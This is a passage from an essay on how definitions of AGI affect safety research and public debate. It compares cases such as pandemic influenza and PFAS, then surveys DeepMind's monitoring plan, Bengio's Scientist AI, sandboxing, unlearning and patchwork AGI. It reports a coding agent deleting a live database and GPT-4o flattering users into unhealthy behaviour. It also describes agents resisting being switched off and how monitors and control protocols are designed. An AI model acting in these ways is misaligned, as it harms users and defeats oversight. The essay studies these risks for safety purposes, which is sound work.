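Experiments like Moonshot's are better evidence than correlations, because they change one thing and show what else changes with it. To test whether hacking skill is separable from general capability, a developer would train two versions of a model, one without the security material, and publish both versions' scores on hacking and general tasks. If only the hacking score fell, the skill would be separable, at least by that method. If the general scores fell too, anyone who wanted a harmless AGI would have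 to accept a less capable one or rely on safeguards.

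## Scientific definitions that were revised with harm at issue

Anyone who defines AGI now has to do it without knowing how far developers can separate general capability from dangerous skills. Scientists in other fields have similarly had to define a kind of epidemic, chemical or illness while people were still arguing about how harmful it was, and governments and companies then acted on the definition.

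The definitions of pandemic influenza, mental disorder and two classes of chemicals were all revised with harm at issue. The definition of a planet is a useful comparison because classifying Pluto as a planet endangered no one.

### Pandemic influenza

From 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) said on its website that an influenza pandemic happens when a new virus, to which people have no immunity, causes epidemics in several parts of the world at once "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, a few weeks after laboratories confirmed the first human cases of swine flu, WHO removed the reference to deaths in response to a CNN reporter's question. It now said only that a pandemic may occur when a virus appears to which people have no immunity. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June.

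Some governments had agreed in advance to buy vaccine if WHO moved to phase 6, its highest alert level. When swine flu turned out milder than experts feared, critics accused WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic to enrich vaccine makers.

WHO replied in *The international response to the influenza pandemic* (2010) that the sentence about enormous numbers of deaths had never been a formal definition. The formal criteria were in its guidelines of 1999, 2005 and 2009, and it had finished the last in February 2009, before anyone knew of the new virus. It also said that it had never required a set level of severity.

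| Guidelines | What had to happen before WHO declared a pandemic | Did severity count? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A new subtype of virus caused several outbreaks in one country and spread to others, in a pattern suggesting that serious illness and death were likely in at least part of the population | Yes |
| 2005 | A new subtype spread widely and continuously in the general population | No |
| 2009 | A virus from animals, or a mixture of animal and human viruses, caused lasting outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and one country in another | No |

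WHO's reply is accurate only on a narrow reading. The 1999 guidelines set no level of severity, but they required signs that the disease would be serious for some people. WHO had dropped that requirement by 2005, four years before the swine flu pandemic.

A change to a technical condition about the virus probably mattered more than the missing words about deaths, which the critics concentrated on. The older guidelines required a new *subtype*, and swine flu was an H1N1 virus, like one that had been causing seasonal flu since 1977. On a strict reading, it wouldn't have counted as a pandemic virus in 2005, however many people it killed.

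ECDC's *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, a commentary from the EU's disease control agency, attributes much of the dispute to people mistaking a description for a definition. In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a committee of outside experts reported finding no evidence of commercial influence. It also found that WHO had delayed declaring a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to sell vaccine. But the committee criticised WHO for changing its web pages without notice or explanation, which made an attempt to be more consistent look like a secret change of definition.

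How severe the pandemic was depends on the measure. Kelly's *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive* puts the death rate at 0.01% to 0.03% of cases, about the same as for seasonal flu. *A Comparison of Etiology, Pathogenesis, Vaccinal and Antiviral Drug Development* gives a worldwide total of between 151,700 and 575,400 deaths. But seasonal flu mostly kills frail old people, while 87% of the Americans who died of swine flu were under 65. According to the review committee, children were seven times as likely to die as in a typical flu season, and working adults were twelve times as likely. Putting severity in the definition would have required deciding whether to count deaths or years of life lost.

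If the definition of a pandemic had required enormous numbers of deaths, WHO would also have had to guess the death toll or wait until it was too late for vaccine. Governments needed to order vaccine before anyone could know how many people would die. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, scientific advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths.

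Kelly proposes defining a pandemic by its spread, measuring severity separately, and using severity to decide how much vaccine to order. Governments might then have bought much less, or none. The review committee also recommended measuring the severity of every influenza epidemic without making it part of the definition, much as astronomers label hazardous asteroids separately. However, *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, described WHO as working to include severity in the general definition.

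This case supports leaving harm out of a definition, but it also shows a risk of doing so. Planners had prepared mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, yet the declaration that triggered their plans depended only on spread. A definition of AGI based on capability could cause the same problem if emergency measures followed automatically from the label. The comparison is weaker when it comes to applying the definition, because general capability has no measure as simple as the number of countries with outbreaks.

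### PFAS chemicals

Manufacturers use per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFASs) to make products resist water, oil and stains. People often call them "forever chemicals" because many last a very long time in the environment. They attracted wide attention around 2000, after researchers reported that two of them, PFOA and PFOS, were hazardous and had spread almost everywhere. People wanted a name for the class because they were concerned about harm, but neither of the two main definitions mentions harm.

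In 2011, the chemist Robert Buck and colleagues defined PFASs as "highly fluorinated aliphatic substances" that contain a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms attached, written −CF3. ("Aliphatic" excludes ring structures like the one in benzene.) In 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a broader definition that covers, with a few exceptions, any substance with at least one −CF3 or −CF2− group. The group that wrote the new definition included officials, academics and Buck, who worked for the chemical company Chemours.

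OECD's *Reconciling Terminology of the Universe of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2021) attributes the change to gaps in the 2011 definition. One close relative of PFOA didn't qualify as a PFAS because its carbon chain ended in a hydrogen atom. If that atom had been one place further along, the chain would have ended in −CF3 and the substance would have qualified. The term "highly fluorinated" was also vague. Fluorine makes up 67.8% of the weight of one compound and 46.7% of the weight of a closely related one, and the definition set no minimum.

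The new rule is exact enough for non-experts to apply, but some of its results are surprising. Tetrafluoroethylene, the gas that manufacturers use to make non-stick coatings, is not a PFAS because its two carbon atoms share a double bond. The coating itself is a PFAS because the double bond becomes a single bond when the molecules join into long chains. The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) is also a PFAS because it has a −CF3 group.

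Classing Prozac as a PFAS does not imply that it is a pollutant like PFOS. The OECD stresses that the term "does not inform whether a compound is harmful or not". It distinguishes the general definition from a *working scope*, the part of the class that someone chooses to address for a particular purpose. A regulator can leave medicines out of its working scope without denying that some of them are PFASs, though the OECD asks it to explain the choice.

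The separation didn't end the argument. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets standards for chemical names, began work on its own definition of PFASs. In *Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs*, Sigmund, Venier and colleagues (2025) warned that the result might exclude fluorinated gases, some plastics or trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent substance that many other PFASs break down into. They suspected political or economic motives, and feared that IUPAC's reputation would help weaken regulation. By mid-July, nearly 300 people from more than 40 countries had signed in support, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists concerned over alternative PFAS definitions* (2025).

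Sigmund and colleagues don't think every PFAS needs the same rules. They point out that Canada accepts the OECD definition but excludes fluorinated plastics from its current measures, and that a proposed EU restriction gives some uses, such as medical products, extra time. If society needs a certain PFAS, they argue, lawmakers should openly exempt it, because changing the definition would hide that decision in a technical term.

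*Comment on "Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs"* (2025) calls these concerns unfounded and says that IUPAC makes no regulatory recommendations. But there was some reason for suspicion. e-mc2.gr's *Scientists warn against attempts to change definition of 'forever chemicals'* quotes a paper by the project's chair that sought a balance between "scientific rigour, economic considerations, and social perspectives" in regulating PFASs. Economic considerations are proper in regulation, so the quotation doesn't prove that they influenced the definition. Five of the statement's twenty authors disclosed that they had worked as paid expert witnesses, but neither side's interests settle which definition is better.

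PFASs can be gases or solids, soluble or insoluble, and reactive or inert, so few general statements are true of all of them. By Carnap's standards, the OECD definition is very exact but only moderately fruitful. It is scientifically useful mainly because fully fluorinated carbon is extremely stable, which helps explain why so many of these substances, or the substances they turn into, persist. Toxicity is harder to generalise about. *Scientists' Statement on Defining PFAS* (2024) says that all well-studied PFASs harm human health, but researchers probably first studied the ones they suspected of being harmful.

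A broad class also has a practical advantage. When regulators acted against PFOS, PFOA and similar long molecules, companies replaced them with other chemicals, many of which were also PFASs. A list limited to substances with proven harms would always have lagged behind these replacements. AI developers could likewise replace a model that regulators had found dangerous with an untested one, and a class based on general capability would still include the new model.

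Proponents of a capability definition of AGI can also separate the class from its working scope, but they can't expect their definition to be as exact. A chemist can draw a molecule and see whether it has a −CF3 group, whereas the capability a language model shows depends on its tools, its memory settings and the skill of its testers.

### Endocrine disruptors

Scientists disagree about whether a substance that interferes with hormones, the body's chemical signals, must also cause harm to count as an endocrine disruptor. In 1996, a group working with the US Environmental Protection Agency defined a disruptor as an outside agent that interferes with the production, transport, action or removal of hormones. In 2002, WHO and its partners in the International Programme on Chemical Safety published a narrower definition, which required a disruptor to alter the working of the hormone system and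 "consequently" cause adverse health effects in an intact organism, its offspring or a population. In 2012, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone researchers, returned to a broad definition that covers any interference with hormone action.

Under the broad definition, a laboratory might only need to show that a chemical blocks a hormone receptor in human cells. Under the WHO definition, researchers need evidence that the chemical harms a whole animal, that it acts on hormones, and that this action causes the harm. If rats that eat a pesticide have fewer young, the pesticide may have disrupted their hormones or damaged their livers, or the rats may have eaten too little because the food tasted bad. The pesticide doesn't meet the WHO definition until researchers can make a convincing case that hormone disruption was the cause.

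Requiring the extra evidence greatly affects how many substances meet the definition. In a 2013 assessment, WHO and the UN Environment Programme said that close to 800 chemicals were known or suspected to be capable of interfering with hormone receptors or with how the body makes or converts hormones. Only a small fraction had been through tests that could reveal effects in whole organisms, so the rest might be harmless or harmful.

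Suppose, for example, that 100 chemicals interfere with hormones, researchers have tested 20 of them on animals, and 10 of the 20 caused harm. A regulator would list all 100 under the broad definition but only those 10 under the WHO definition. If the untested chemicals are harmful at the same rate as the tested ones, 50 of the 100 are harmful, so the broad list includes 50 harmless chemicals and the WHO list omits 40 harmful ones.

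The choice mattered especially in the European Union, where the law bans pesticides that disrupt human hormones unless people's exposure to them is negligible. Similar rules apply to biocides, which include disinfectants and rat poisons. Whether a product could stay on the market might therefore depend on the definition. Legislators told the European Commission to produce scientific criteria by December 2013.

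The Commission missed the deadline because it wanted to assess the economic and other effects first. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law and that the assessment did not justify the delay. The Commission proposed criteria based on the WHO definition in June 2016. In October 2017, the European Parliament blocked the version for pesticides because it would have exempted some products designed to disrupt insect hormones. Both sets of criteria came into use in 2018, more than four years late.

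In December 2020, the EU refused to renew its approval of mancozeb, a widely used fungicide, partly because it met the new criteria for endocrine disruptors. The EU also found that it needed a way to deal with weaker evidence, so in 2023 it added endocrine disruption to its general system for labelling hazardous chemicals, with one category for known or presumed disruptors and another for suspected ones. WHO and its partners had suggested something similar in 2002, when they defined a "potential endocrine disruptor" alongside the main term.

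Much of the argument was about how strong the evidence had to be and whether a chemical that was harmful only in large doses should count, so the decision to include harm does not fully explain the delay. Manufacturers would presumably also have fought a broader definition, because it would have threatened more products.

If a system counts as an AGI only after it has been shown to be dangerous, an untested model doesn't count, and a developer who wants to avoid the label has a reason not to test thoroughly. The EU weakens this incentive for pesticide companies by making them submit safety data before it approves a product. A danger-based definition of AGI would need a similar rule, but it could be applied before a disaster. An adverse effect in laboratory rats is evidence of a hazard to people before anyone is harmed, and a test on an isolated computer network can provide comparable evidence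 about an AI model.

### Mental disorder

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) sets out the criteria American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Its revised third edition, from 1987, allowed a diagnosis of major depression if someone had enough of the listed symptoms for two weeks and nothing else explained them. The fourth edition, DSM-IV, added in 1994 that the symptoms must cause "clinically significant distress or impairment". It added the same requirement to many other diagnoses, including at least some in every major group except schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders, whose symptoms were considered serious enough in themselves.

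The DSM-IV task force hoped to avoid diagnosing people whose troubles were mild. Its fiercest argument was about depression, according to *Setting Boundaries for Psychiatric Disorders*, an editorial in a psychiatric journal. Members disagreed about whether low mood, poor sleep, loss of appetite and lack of energy amounted to an illness on their own, or whether the symptoms also had to disrupt the person's life.

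Two large surveys had found that 28% to 30% of Americans had a mental or substance use disorder in a given year, far more than the health system could treat. In *Revised prevalence estimates of mental disorders in the United States*, Narrow and colleagues (2002) reanalyzed the answers of 20,861 people in one survey and 8,098 in the other. They kept a case only if the person's symptoms had interfered with their life, or if the person had told a professional about the symptoms or taken medication for them.

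Among people aged 18 to 54, this reduced the share with any disorder by 17% in one survey and 32% in the other. In the second survey, the share with anxiety disorders fell from 19% to 12%. The revised estimate for all adults was 18.5%, about 19 million fewer Americans than the 28% figure implied.

The new criterion caused only part of that fall. Applying the reductions to the original figures gives roughly 23% (28 × 0.83) and 20% (30 × 0.68), although the age groups don't match exactly. The final estimate is lower than either, partly because Narrow and colleagues took the lower of the two surveys' figures for each diagnosis.

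They thought the lower figures were more valid because the remaining cases had stronger links with disability and suicidal behaviour. This is weaker support than it seems, because researchers who count only people whose symptoms interfere with their lives should expect to find more disability among them.

Jerome Wakefield, who studies the concept of mental disorder, and the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on the third edition, objected that the revised figures measured the need for treatment rather than the number of disorders. For example, two women might have identical panic attacks that neither lets interfere with her life. If one lives near a clinic and takes medication, while the other lives hours from the nearest doctor and has told nobody, only the first has a disorder under the revised method. Whether someone has a disorder then depends partly on local services,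 much as a risk-based definition would make whether a system is AGI depend on who has access to it.

Requiring distress can also exclude clear cases. DSM-IV at first required distress or impairment for Tourette's disorder, so a child with constant tics would not have qualified if the tics didn't bother them or affect their schoolwork or friendships. A revision in 2000 removed the requirement for tic disorders. It also changed the criteria for paedophilia, because the 1994 wording required harm to the abuser rather than to the victim, and so could have excluded an abuser who felt no distress.

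In a 1992 paper, Wakefield had proposed a different way of including harm. He defined a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*, so a condition must be both harmful and a dysfunction to count. A dysfunction is the failure of some mechanism in the body or mind to do what it evolved to do, and he regarded whether such a failure has occurred as a question of fact. Whether the result is harmful depends on the values of the person's society.

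| | Mechanism works as designed | Mechanism fails |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | Ordinary health | Fused toes |
| Harm | Grief after a death | Severe depression with no outside cause |

Fused toes result from a failure of development, but they rarely trouble anyone, so they aren't a disorder. Grief is very painful, but Wakefield thinks it is a healthy response to loss. The DSM-IV criterion covers only distress and impairment, so it can't distinguish grief from depression, and the manual needed a separate rule for recently bereaved people.

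Wakefield's account is the best model here for a definition of AGI that includes danger. "Capable enough" would replace dysfunction as the factual condition, and "could do serious harm" would be a separate condition that involves values. If a system didn't qualify, everyone could see which condition it failed. Philosophers have disputed the evolutionary part of Wakefield's account, because nobody can be sure what many mental mechanisms evolved to do, but a definition of AGI wouldn't need that part.

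The model also shows why harm may suit the definition of disorder better than that of AGI. People identify disorders mainly to learn who needs help, and a doctor has little to treat in a condition that harms nobody. Bower wrote in *Disorder Decline* that the outcome of the dispute over Narrow's figures would almost certainly affect efforts to expand insurance for mental illness. The term "AGI" has no such settled purpose, and an engineer who wants to know what a system can do can still use it when the system is harmless.

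### Planets

Astronomers had no official definition of a planet until 2006. They had called Pluto a planet since its discovery in 1930, but later found many other icy bodies in the same region. One of them, now called Eris, at first seemed larger than Pluto, so either Eris was a planet too or Pluto's status was in doubt.

In August 2006, a committee of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) proposed defining a planet as any body that orbits a star and that its own gravity has made round, excluding stars and moons of planets. This would have given the solar system twelve planets immediately and probably dozens more later. Members objected, and eight days later they approved a different definition. A planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto met only the first two conditions and became a dwarf planet.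 The 424 astronomers who voted made up less than 5% of the IAU's members.

The condition about clearing an orbit matches a large gap in nature. In 2006, the astronomer Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Earth has about 1.7 million times the mass of everything else in its zone, and Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of everything else in its own. No known body in the solar system is near the borderline, so astronomers don't have to argue about exactly where to draw it.

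Many planetary scientists rejected the definition all the same. Within days, more than 300 researchers signed a petition promising not to use it. Planetary scientists study features such as volcanoes, atmospheres and underground oceans, which depend much more on a body's size and composition than on what else is in its orbit. In 2017, Kirby Runyon, Alan Stern and colleagues proposed a definition based only on the body itself, under which a planet is roughly anything massive enough to be round that has never been a star. This includes Pluto, the Moon and more than a hundred other bodies in the solar system. Philip Metzger and colleagues later searched two centuries of research and found only one paper, from 1802, that required a planet to have cleared its orbit.

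Both groups can defend their usage by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, because they want to explain different things. People who study how the solar system formed have good reason to separate the few bodies that dominate their orbits from the many that don't, and geologists have good reason to group Pluto with Mars. Under the IAU's definition, the same body could be a planet in one orbit and not in another, much as a model's autonomy depends on its permissions.

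The two usages have coexisted for twenty years without much trouble. NASA's New Horizons probe was already on its way to Pluto when the vote took place, and it still flew past in 2015 and sent back pictures. No contract or safety rule depended on whether Pluto was a planet. People can't use "AGI" in different senses as freely when the term appears in a contract, such as the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

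This case also suggests that not every dispute over a definition is about harm or money, since astronomers had little of either at stake and still divided into camps.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was harm in the definition? | What depended on the definition | Errors and problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | In the 1999 criteria and in a website description until May 2009, but not in the criteria WHO applied | The level of alert, national plans and some vaccine contracts | Plans for a severe disease took effect for a milder one, and many people lost trust in WHO |
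| PFASs | No | The starting point for chemical rules, and the choice of test methods | The name covers very different substances, and people suspect one another of redefining it for profit |
| Endocrine disruptors | Yes, in the WHO and EU definitions | Whether the EU allows a pesticide or biocide | Harmful substances can escape if nobody has tested them, and the criteria came years late |
| Mental disorder | Yes, for many diagnoses | Diagnosis, estimates of how many people need treatment, and arguments over insurance | Some people with clear symptoms didn't qualify, and researchers confused having a disorder with needing treatment |
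| Planet | No | Very little outside astronomy | Two groups of scientists use the word differently |

Definitions that required harm tended to exclude too much. An untested chemical did not qualify even though it might have been dangerous, and neither did a cheerful child with tics who plainly had the condition. When scientists left harm out of a definition, the more common problem was that people treated very different members of the class alike. Governments responded to a mild pandemic with plans for a severe one, and readers may assume that Prozac is toxic because it is a "forever chemical".

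Those errors aren't equally easy to correct. A government can attach a severity measure to a pandemic, or leave medicines out of a rule on PFASs, without changing the definition. If the definition requires harm, regulators who want to cover untested cases need another category, such as the EU's suspected disruptors. This is a reason to leave danger out of the definition of AGI, but only if someone adds a separate measure of danger, and nobody had a good measure of pandemic severity ready in 2009.

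These five cases can't show how often any of this happens, because they were chosen for involving harm or a famous argument over the definition. A definition that worked without dispute for decades would have had little chance of being included. Five different cases might support the opposite conclusion. Toxicologists, for example, have long used the word "poison" without a scandal over its definition.

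The number of errors is also hard to compare across cases, because we rarely know what would have happened under the other definition. WHO might have faced as much criticism if it had waited for more deaths and the virus had then become more lethal. A narrower definition of PFASs might have led to better rules for the most harmful ones, or to more pollution from the rest.

Five cases are enough to refute some sweeping claims. The definition of mental disorder shows that a field can include harm in its definitions and still do useful research. The definition of PFASs shows that leaving harm out doesn't prevent commercial interests from influencing a definition, or at least doesn't stop people from suspecting that they have.

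Narrow and colleagues come closest to an experiment, because they applied two definitions to the same people's answers and counted the difference. Researchers would learn more about AGI from a similar study than from comparisons with viruses and planets. They could classify 50 AI systems under a capability definition, an autonomy definition and a danger definition, then see which systems changed category and which of those later caused harm.

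## What each definition does to safety research

Safety researchers have to choose what to study before anyone knows which systems will cause harm. A definition of AGI can influence that choice, because people who want to make "AGI" safe must decide which systems the term covers. Their published plans show the scope they chose and the reasons they gave. Readers can only infer what the researchers would have studied under another definition, or whether money or attention would have gone elsewhere.

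### A plan based on a level of capability

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for preventing AGI from seriously harming humanity. The paper bases its plan on the fourth level of the company's grid, a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It calls this level "Exceptional AGI" instead of "Virtuoso AGI".

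Because this definition doesn't mention autonomy, the plan covers chatbots as well as agents. Shah and colleagues expect the same general approach to work for both. In that approach, AI systems help people judge other systems' work, and monitors that use little compute pass suspicious cases to slower, more careful ones. The details differ, since agents need strict limits on their tools more than chatbots do. A team that defined AGI as autonomous might have left chatbots out of its plan, even though someone could use one to help make a weapon.

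The capability level only partly explains the plan's scope. Shah and colleagues use it as an illustration and say that no single level marks where the risks begin, because different harms require different abilities. They leave out some risks for other reasons. They exclude mistakes, in which a system does harm without knowing it, because ordinary safety engineering should deal with most of them. They also exclude "structural" risks, which come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, because these often need new institutions and a separate solution for each risk.

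Shah and colleagues also postponed work on *goal drift*, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. They did so partly because models were still poor at learning on the spot, a skill that the ARC-AGI tests measure. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up, which weakens that reason for waiting but doesn't show that the model's goals drift. Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring this skill so that they would notice if the risk became more plausible. An overall capability level would be a poor substitute, because a model could become much better at learning while remaining below the 99th percentile at other tasks.

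A capability definition can also give developers a list of things to build. Hendrycks and colleagues, who based their definition on ten mental abilities, identified long-term memory storage as a critical deficit in the models they tested. A company that wanted to announce AGI could treat that as a target, though it would be hard to show that the definition made the difference, because customers want better memory anyway. The same list can help safety researchers prepare for abilities before models have them. For example, a model with long-term memory may behave differently after a month of use than it did in tests before release.

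### Capable systems that are not agents

Yoshua Bengio's research programme deliberately leaves out this kind of memory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would develop theories to account for data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true, carrying nothing over from one question to the next. A Scientist AI would therefore probably score zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and so fail a definition that Bengio signed.

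Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They think dangerous agency requires all three, so they want to keep the intelligence, greatly limit the ability to act, and eliminate the goals. They want this because they think people could lose control of a capable agent, for example because staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal.

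This programme doesn't depend on a definition of AGI that includes autonomy, even though autonomy is its main concern. Bengio and colleagues use "AGI" for systems with intelligence comparable to that of humans, and treat agency as a further property. They also think there may be no definite "AGI moment", only a steady increase in risk as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later developed a mathematical argument for the part that makes predictions, called the Predictor. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people like, which can teach a model to influence people. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers would never count as a reward. The data would also distinguish facts from claims. If an engineer wrote that a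 bridge was safe, the Predictor would treat this as a fact about what the engineer wrote, and estimate separately whether the bridge was safe.

Before releasing an answer, a guardrail would compare the odds of harm with and without it. Suppose the odds of some disaster are 1 to 999 if the system stays silent and 10 to 990 if it answers. Answering multiplies the odds by about ten, so a guardrail that allowed them to double at most would withhold the answer.

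The Predictor also acts as the guardrail, so it could allow harm by underestimating the danger. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose underestimates are large enough to be dangerous. A disaster would require coordinated errors on many questions, and training doesn't reward such coordination. Suppose, for simplicity, that a disaster requires errors on six questions, each with a 10% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of all six is one in a million. If they share a cause, such as missing data about one chemical, the chance could be close to 10%.

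The proof doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard, so it offers little protection against that kind of shared blind spot. The proof also assumes a reliable way to separate facts from claims. The paper sets requirements for such a method but doesn't provide a finished one.

The proof also doesn't rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could ask a Scientist AI what to do next to achieve a goal, carry out its advice, report the result and ask again. A Scientist AI might therefore count as AGI if the definition required only that a system be easy to make autonomous.

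*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic objection. It calls the plan "not doable" and suggests that enough intelligence can easily lead to goals and the ability to act. If so, designing a very capable system as a predictor would not be enough to keep it from becoming an agent. The post does welcome the plan's short-term step of training an existing model to predict what might go wrong with a user's request.

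Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero lists the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences among its early donors. These sources show that donors paid for research on non-agentic AI, but not whether any definition of AGI influenced them or what they would otherwise have funded.

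### Limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The Singapore consensus includes Aguirre's picture of AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. It treats systems with all three properties as the hardest to control and recommends research on limiting each property, including in systems that perform safety-critical functions.

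For autonomy, it recommends *sandboxing*, which restricts what an agent can affect. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database. An agent that could change only a copy of the data would have done much less damage.

To limit generality, the consensus recommends *machine unlearning*, which suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject such as biological hazards. Unlearning also removes some legitimate uses, and it is hard to make permanent. Even the best methods resist deliberate retraining for only several hundred steps. Removing the material from the data before training can work better. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained without text on biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than models treated after training.

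For intelligence, it recommends matching the system to the difficulty and danger of the job. Many people use chatbots to look up facts or summarise documents, which doesn't require the most capable model.

Unlearning does not fit well under generality. A model that has unlearned virology can still translate, calculate and write programs, so it is almost as general as before. It is less hazardous, but hazard is not one of Aguirre's three properties. Someone who used only those properties to choose research projects might overlook the reason to work on unlearning.

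The consensus also uses two definitions of AGI. Its glossary defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and says this implies a high degree of autonomy. In Aguirre's definition, autonomy is a separate property that engineers can limit. The difference doesn't seem to affect the recommendations, because a researcher can build a better sandbox under either definition.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

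Researchers can also test a model for danger without deciding whether it is an AGI. Shah and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers first work out how someone could use AI to cause severe harm and which abilities that would require. The researchers then design tasks that test those abilities and choose a score above which misuse becomes plausible. A model that scores below the threshold needs no special safeguards against that kind of misuse. If a model scores above it, the developer restricts access and asks testers to try to get past the restrictions.

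An *uplift study* measures how much a model helps people do a task. For example, researchers might give 40 people a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon, and give another 40 the same task and access to a model. If 6 people succeed without the model and 18 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. This result is better evidence than an exam score of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because a model can score well on an exam and still give poor explanations.

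Like hazard labels, such tests cover only the dangers that someone thinks of, and testers also have to get the model to show them. The Singapore consensus notes that a model could behave worse than anything testers find. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

Harm can also come from combining ordinary abilities. Someone who wanted to defraud a hospital could ask a model to explain how hospitals pay their suppliers, write a polite payment reminder and design a company website. None of these requests needs a dangerous ability, and the model might reasonably agree to each. Testers could examine the whole fraud as one task, but they can't examine every combination, because even 50 abilities form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

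One reason to measure general capability alongside specific dangers is that abilities can be dangerous in combination. Testers can't tell from a high general score which combination will cause trouble, but they can tell that a model has many abilities to combine and that checking a short list of dangerous skills may not be enough.

### General ability spread across many systems

The abilities in such a combination needn't all belong to one system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear as a *patchwork AGI*, a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI. In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. One agent plans the report, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them.

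They expect businesses to build such networks because using the most capable model for every task is expensive. But they argue that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. If four companies each supply one agent, each company can test its own agent thoroughly without anyone testing the four together. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for misuse. If danger comes from combining parts that are easy to copy, safeguards on one part won't help much, because an attacker can rebuild that part without the safeguards.

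Testers can miss this possibility, depending on how they apply a capability definition. When they want to measure one model's capability, it makes sense to forbid that model from handing its thinking to another AI. But if they test only individual models under this rule, they could conclude that there is no AGI while a network is doing everything an AGI could do. They would also need to test the network as a system, which they could do with the same list of abilities.

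A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across many subjects. Investigators could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. The proposed safeguards resemble rules for financial markets. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, agents doing risky work would put down a deposit they could lose, and automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that seemed to be getting out of control. People would approve important actions, although Tomašev and colleagues admit there might be too many to check.

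The argument that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents relies partly on the limits of individual models in 2025, when most could not complete software tasks that took a skilled person three hours. Individual models have become much more capable since then, so a patchwork may not come first. The cost argument doesn't depend on which comes first, because a business may still prefer several cheap agents to one expensive model.

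This new picture of AGI has already influenced another research agenda. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites the patchwork hypothesis and aims to detect and govern AGI-level abilities in either a single system or a network. The influence is documented in this case, but it concerns what counts as one system, not whether that system must be autonomous or dangerous.

### Research without the label

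One could object that the definition hardly matters to research, because people can study how AI systems behave without calling any of them AGI. Shah and colleagues say that their categories of risk apply to AI in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that systems in a 2025 ARC-AGI competition solved about a quarter of a private set of reasoning problems that people find easy. That result is the same under any definition of AGI.

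The objection is convincing for research on behaviour, but less convincing for decisions about how to allocate time and money. A funder who supports only "AGI safety" might reject a project on chatbots if AGI had to be autonomous, or postpone work on a dangerous model because it fell short of AGI in some other way. This is plausible, but the research plans don't show it happening. To find out, someone would need to compare the projects funders accepted and rejected under different definitions.

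An organisation may still study risks that its own plan excludes. Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan excluded risks from interactions among many agents. In December, researchers at the company published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which is about those interactions. One of the researchers, Sébastien Krier, had also worked on the plan.

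## What each definition does to public debate

A researcher who dislikes someone else's definition of AGI can state a different one and keep working, but people who hear on the news that AGI has arrived usually have to guess what the speaker meant. In September 2026, two prominent speakers gave the public very little explanation of what they meant by the term.

### The announcements of September 2026

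OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In an interview about it, Greg Brockman said people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, possibly with Astra. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said without qualification that "AGI has arrived".

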